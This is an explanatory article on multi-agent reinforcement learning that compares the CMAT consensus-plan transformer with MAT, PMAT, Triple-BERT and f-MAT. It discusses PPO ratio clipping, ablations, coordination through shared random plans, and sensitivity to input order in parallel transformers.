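Zhao and colleagues train CMAT with single-agent PPO, as if the team were one agent whose action is the whole list. The ratio is

r = [ π₁(a₁ | o, c) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, c) ] / [ π₁,old(a₁ | o, c_old) × … × πₙ,old(aₙ | o, c_old) ]

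Here c_old is the plan the old network produced in the same situation. The gradient flows back through the action probabilities and then c, so the network learns to plan and to follow plans at the same time.

MAT clips each agent's ratio separately, so in the earlier example with ε = 0.05 the joint ratio reached 1.096. CMAT clips the product of the ratios and would have stopped at 1.05. In a team of 27, the product reaches 1.05 when the agents' ratios average only about 1.002. CMAT therefore limits changes to the joint policy more tightly than MAT, especially in a large team, and this difference could affect scores whether or not the agents choose in sequence.

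Zhao and colleagues also expect this design to ease the credit-assignment problem they see in MAT. They argue that a bad result counts against the current plan, while the same action keeps its probability under a better plan. This may not hold in practice, because the update also lowers the action's probability directly, and that change can carry over to other plans since one network handles them all.

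### No decision order, but as many steps

CMAT has no decision order, so its designer does not have to fix one or add a network to learn one, as in PMAT. But CMAT is not necessarily faster than MAT. By default, it uses as many refinement steps as there are agents (m = n), so ten agents need ten steps in a row, just as MAT needs ten decoder runs. Unlike MAT, CMAT lets the designer choose fewer steps, but Zhao and colleagues found that n steps worked better than n/2.

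Updates may even take longer in CMAT than in MAT, which needs only one pass through the decoder. CMAT's vectors e₁ to eₘ change whenever the network's parameters change, so CMAT has to recalculate them one after another in every pass over the data.

### Nine scenarios, five runs each

Zhao and colleagues compared CMAT with MAT, PMAT, HAPPO, MAPPO and Triple-BERT. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Triple-BERT*, designed this last method, which also has no decision order, to match drivers with passengers. The tests covered three benchmarks:

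- In StarCraft, the battles were MMM2, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.
- The simulated robots were a four-legged robot with eight agents, and a running robot and a two-legged walker with six agents each.
- The football scenarios were the easy counter-attack, pass and shoot, and three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper.

Each method had five training runs per scenario. Zhao and colleagues report that CMAT did best in most scenarios, and that its results varied about as much between runs as those of MAT and PMAT, or less. They show learning curves but no table of final scores, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

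Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the trained CMAT in two versions, one that updated only the planning and one that updated only the action networks. Both versions did better than every other method in all nine scenarios, but they started from a fully trained CMAT and so had more training than CMAT itself. Zhao and colleagues do not give the number of additional steps or describe a similar second phase for the other methods. The extra training could explain part of this lead, so the results before fine-tuning are the fairer comparison.

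Hardware limits also meant that Zhao and colleagues could run only eight copies of each environment at a time, whereas MAT's original StarCraft experiments used 32. With 100 time steps per copy, a batch would shrink from 3,200 joint decisions to 800. They acknowledge that this may have kept the methods from reaching their best performance, but consider the comparison fair because all the methods had the same limit. However, smaller batches make the advantage estimates noisier, which may harm some methods more than others.

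### Which part of the design helps?

Zhao and colleagues tried several changes to CMAT, again with five runs each. When the agents used only the last vector eₘ instead of the combination of e₀ to eₘ, performance fell in most scenarios. They also tried 0, n/2 and 2n refinement steps and concluded that n was a good default. They suggest that too few steps may leave the plan unfinished and too many may add redundant information.

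With zero steps, the agents still receive a plan based on e₀, so this test measures the value of refining the plan, not how well the agents would do without one. A more direct test would remove c and keep the encoder, the critic and the joint ratio.

Zhao and colleagues argue that CMAT would reduce to Triple-BERT if the agents ignored the plan. But Triple-BERT in its original form also uses a different learning algorithm, so the plan is not the only difference between the two methods. Zhao and colleagues also take the strong results from fine-tuning only the action networks as evidence that the plan is useful, but those networks could have improved through extra training alone.

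Zhao and colleagues' theoretical argument for the plan is more modest. Each encoding ôᵢ can already contain information about every agent's observation, so a large enough encoder could choose the same actions without c. They argue that refinement saves parameters, because the decoder uses the same layers at every step. Reducing the error to 1% takes seven rounds of refinement if each round halves the remaining error, and 44 if each removes only a tenth of it. In the second case, an encoder with separate parameters in each layer would need 44 layers, while CMAT could run one decoder block 44 times.

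Another theorem limits how much return the team loses by choosing in parallel. It assumes that, once the plan is known, the value of a joint action is roughly a sum of one value per agent. If this sum is wrong by at most δ, the best policy of this form falls short of the optimum by at most

2δ / (1 − γ)

In the XOR game, the best possible sum assigns 0.5 to every joint action, so δ = 0.5. With γ = 0, the limit is 1, the whole reward. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in a game where each agent's right action depends entirely on the other's. CMAT can still represent a perfect policy for this game by giving each agent a fixed action, but Zhao and colleagues say their theorems do not show whether training will find such a policy.

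If CMAT's lead over MAT holds in other tests, much of MAT's success probably comes from sharing information and training the team as a whole. Both methods pool all the observations, but only MAT lets an agent respond to the actions its teammates have already chosen. In the football test with HAPPO, seeing teammates' choices made no clear difference, which is also consistent with this explanation.

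The difference between the two methods also shrinks as training progresses. If ten agents each independently follow a plan 99% of the time, all ten follow it in about 90% of time steps. In the other 10%, MAT's later agents could adapt to an earlier agent's unusual action, but CMAT's could not. If the program takes each agent's most probable action during testing, all ten follow the plan every time.

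### One situation, one plan

CMAT's plan depends only on the joint observation. In the aisle with two lanes, the robots can learn to choose (left, right) or (right, left), but they cannot choose each pair half of the time in the same situation without collisions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in an appendix. A longer consensus vector would not remove the limit, because the same observations would still produce the same vector.

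This need not lower the team's reward. Zolfimoselo and colleagues proved that one fixed joint action per situation is enough for the highest expected return when the controller has all the information. CMAT can also use different conventions in different situations, so the robots could pass on one side near a workstation and on the other elsewhere.

The limit matters more when the team needs to vary its actions. Like other parallel policies, CMAT explores inefficiently when actions have to fit together, and it has trouble imitating recordings that mix two conventions.

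### A random plan could mix conventions

The limit would disappear if the program drew the plan at random, just as a shared random bit lets parallel agents use both solutions of the XOR game. The probability of a joint action would then be an average over the possible plans:

π(a | o) = Σ_c π_c(c | o) × π₁(a₁ | o, c) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, c)

A controller that draws a plan before all the agents choose in parallel is itself using a short sequential policy. This policy takes two random steps regardless of the number of agents, whereas MAT takes one per agent.

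The number of plans the team needs depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues prove that d plans can produce exactly the joint policies that are mixtures of at most d parallel ones. Two plans are enough for the XOR game. The permutation game with four agents needs 24 plans to use every solution, because within a single plan no agent can vary its action without risking a duplicate. With ten agents, it needs 10! = 3,628,800. About 22 random bits are enough to label that many plans, but the network still has to learn which actions each label stands for. A sequential policy can learn the simpler rule "take an action that nobody has taken yet".

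Zhao and colleagues leave random plans to future work. They expect the added randomness to make training less stable, and PPO's ratio would also have to account for the plan's probability.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on separate agents like those that had mixed up the two solutions of the XOR game. When both agents received the same random signal, their actions clustered around the two valid pairs.

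Agents that share a random signal do not need to exchange observations or actions to coordinate. They could even generate the signal themselves by starting identical random-number generators from the same seed and keeping their clocks synchronised.

A shared signal can also link the agents' exploration. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2023)* describes two agents that have to meet while moving upwards, though each can observe only its own position. A common random number influences both agents' movements in a coordinated way, while separate random numbers keep some of their exploration independent.

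### Plans without full central information

In CMAT, one controller needs every observation. *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead has each agent infer the plan from its own observation. During training, the agents learn to assign different views of the same state to the same category, which each agent then uses as an extra input. The agents do not communicate while the system runs.

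This can work only if each agent's view is enough to identify the category. In the earlier example, only agent 1 can see the lamp, so agent 2 cannot infer whether the plan is "red" or "green".

Fan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Collaboration via Graph Modeling in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise called f-MAT, which is also based on MAT. It divides the agents into overlapping groups, such as traffic lights at neighbouring junctions. Each group has a vector that starts as the average of its members' observations. Information passes from agents to their groups and back, and an agent that belongs to two groups passes information between them. After a few rounds, all agents choose their actions in parallel.

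The amount of computation depends on the number of links between agents and groups. With 100 traffic lights in 50 groups of four, each exchange needs 200 attention scores in each direction, whereas attention between all pairs of lights needs 10,000. Fan and colleagues report better results than strong comparison methods in traffic scheduling and power control. However, the designer has to choose suitable groups, and information from a distant junction may take several rounds to arrive.

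### Matching drivers with passengers

Triple-BERT coordinates its choices with an optimisation program instead of a shared plan. With 1,000 drivers and ten orders, there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Like CMAT, it has an encoder without position codes, which processes all drivers and orders together. The network then calculates the probability that each driver takes each order, or none.

Suppose two drivers have these probabilities:

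| | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Driver 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If each driver took their most probable order, both would go to A. Triple-BERT multiplies the drivers' probabilities for each valid assignment. Sending driver 1 to A and driver 2 to B scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while sending driver 1 to B and driver 2 to A scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. An integer program, a standard tool for choosing the best combination under fixed rules, finds the assignment with the highest product and never gives one order to two drivers.

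On taxi data from Manhattan, Zhao and Li's system achieved a reward 11.95% higher than the best earlier method. It served 4.26% more orders and cut pickup times by 22.25%. In a second test with a different set of Manhattan trips, it served 88% of orders, compared with 80% for the strongest competitor, though passengers had slightly longer detours.

These tests of Triple-BERT show that a parallel network can coordinate a large fleet when the designer can write down which choices conflict. Such rules are harder to write for a football attack. The tests compared Triple-BERT with other ride-sharing methods but not with MAT, so they do not show whether sequential generation would have done better.

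Triple-BERT also needed ordinary multi-agent training. Zhao and Li first trained parts of the network as if each driver were an independent agent, which gave them many more training examples. Without this stage, training did not converge.

### When a parallel transformer depends on the input order

Agents that choose in parallel have no decision order, but the order in which they appear in the network's input can still affect their actions. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, trained a parallel transformer with PPO on a task in which agents must spread out over landmarks. They then shuffled the agents in the input and matched each output back to its agent. With three agents, an agent's most probable action changed 49.8% of the time.

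The network adds a learned code to each place in its input list, so an agent that moves to another place in the list gets the code that belonged to a teammate. MAT avoids this by attaching the agent's number to its observation, so the number moves with the agent.

Thakur and Singhal tried to reduce the effect with a penalty for outputs that changed after shuffling. They also measured how often all agents chose the same action:

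| Team | Weight of penalty | Actions changed by shuffling | Steps on which all agents acted alike | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | None | 49.8% | 18.7% | −34.67 |
| 3 agents | 0.01 | 19.6% | 73.9% | −41.75 |
| 3 agents | 0.05 | 11.2% | 87.8% | −34.13 |
| 4 agents | None | 33.1% | 58.2% | −58.43 |
| 4 agents | 0.0005 | 12.1% | 81.1% | −43.12 |
| 4 agents | 0.01 | 0% | 100% | −28.04 |
| 4 agents | 0.05 | 0% | 100% | −82.00 |

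With the weaker penalty, shuffling changed far fewer of the three agents' actions, but the agents also acted alike much more often. A network that gives every agent the same output gets no penalty, since shuffling identical outputs changes nothing. Thakur and Singhal therefore recommend measuring both the variety of actions and the effect of shuffling.

The three-agent results average only three training runs, and each four-agent result comes from a single run. Thakur and Singhal write that a weight of 0.0005 gave the best return with four agents, but their table shows a higher return for a weight of 0.01. In the 0.01 run, all four agents chose the same action as one another at every step. If such a team scores best, the other four-agent teams had probably not learned to cover the landmarks well, so their returns are weak evidence of how much acting alike hurts a team.

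CMAT does not need this penalty, because its encoder has no position codes. But like any parallel policy that all agents share, it needs agent numbers to tell apart two agents with identical observations.
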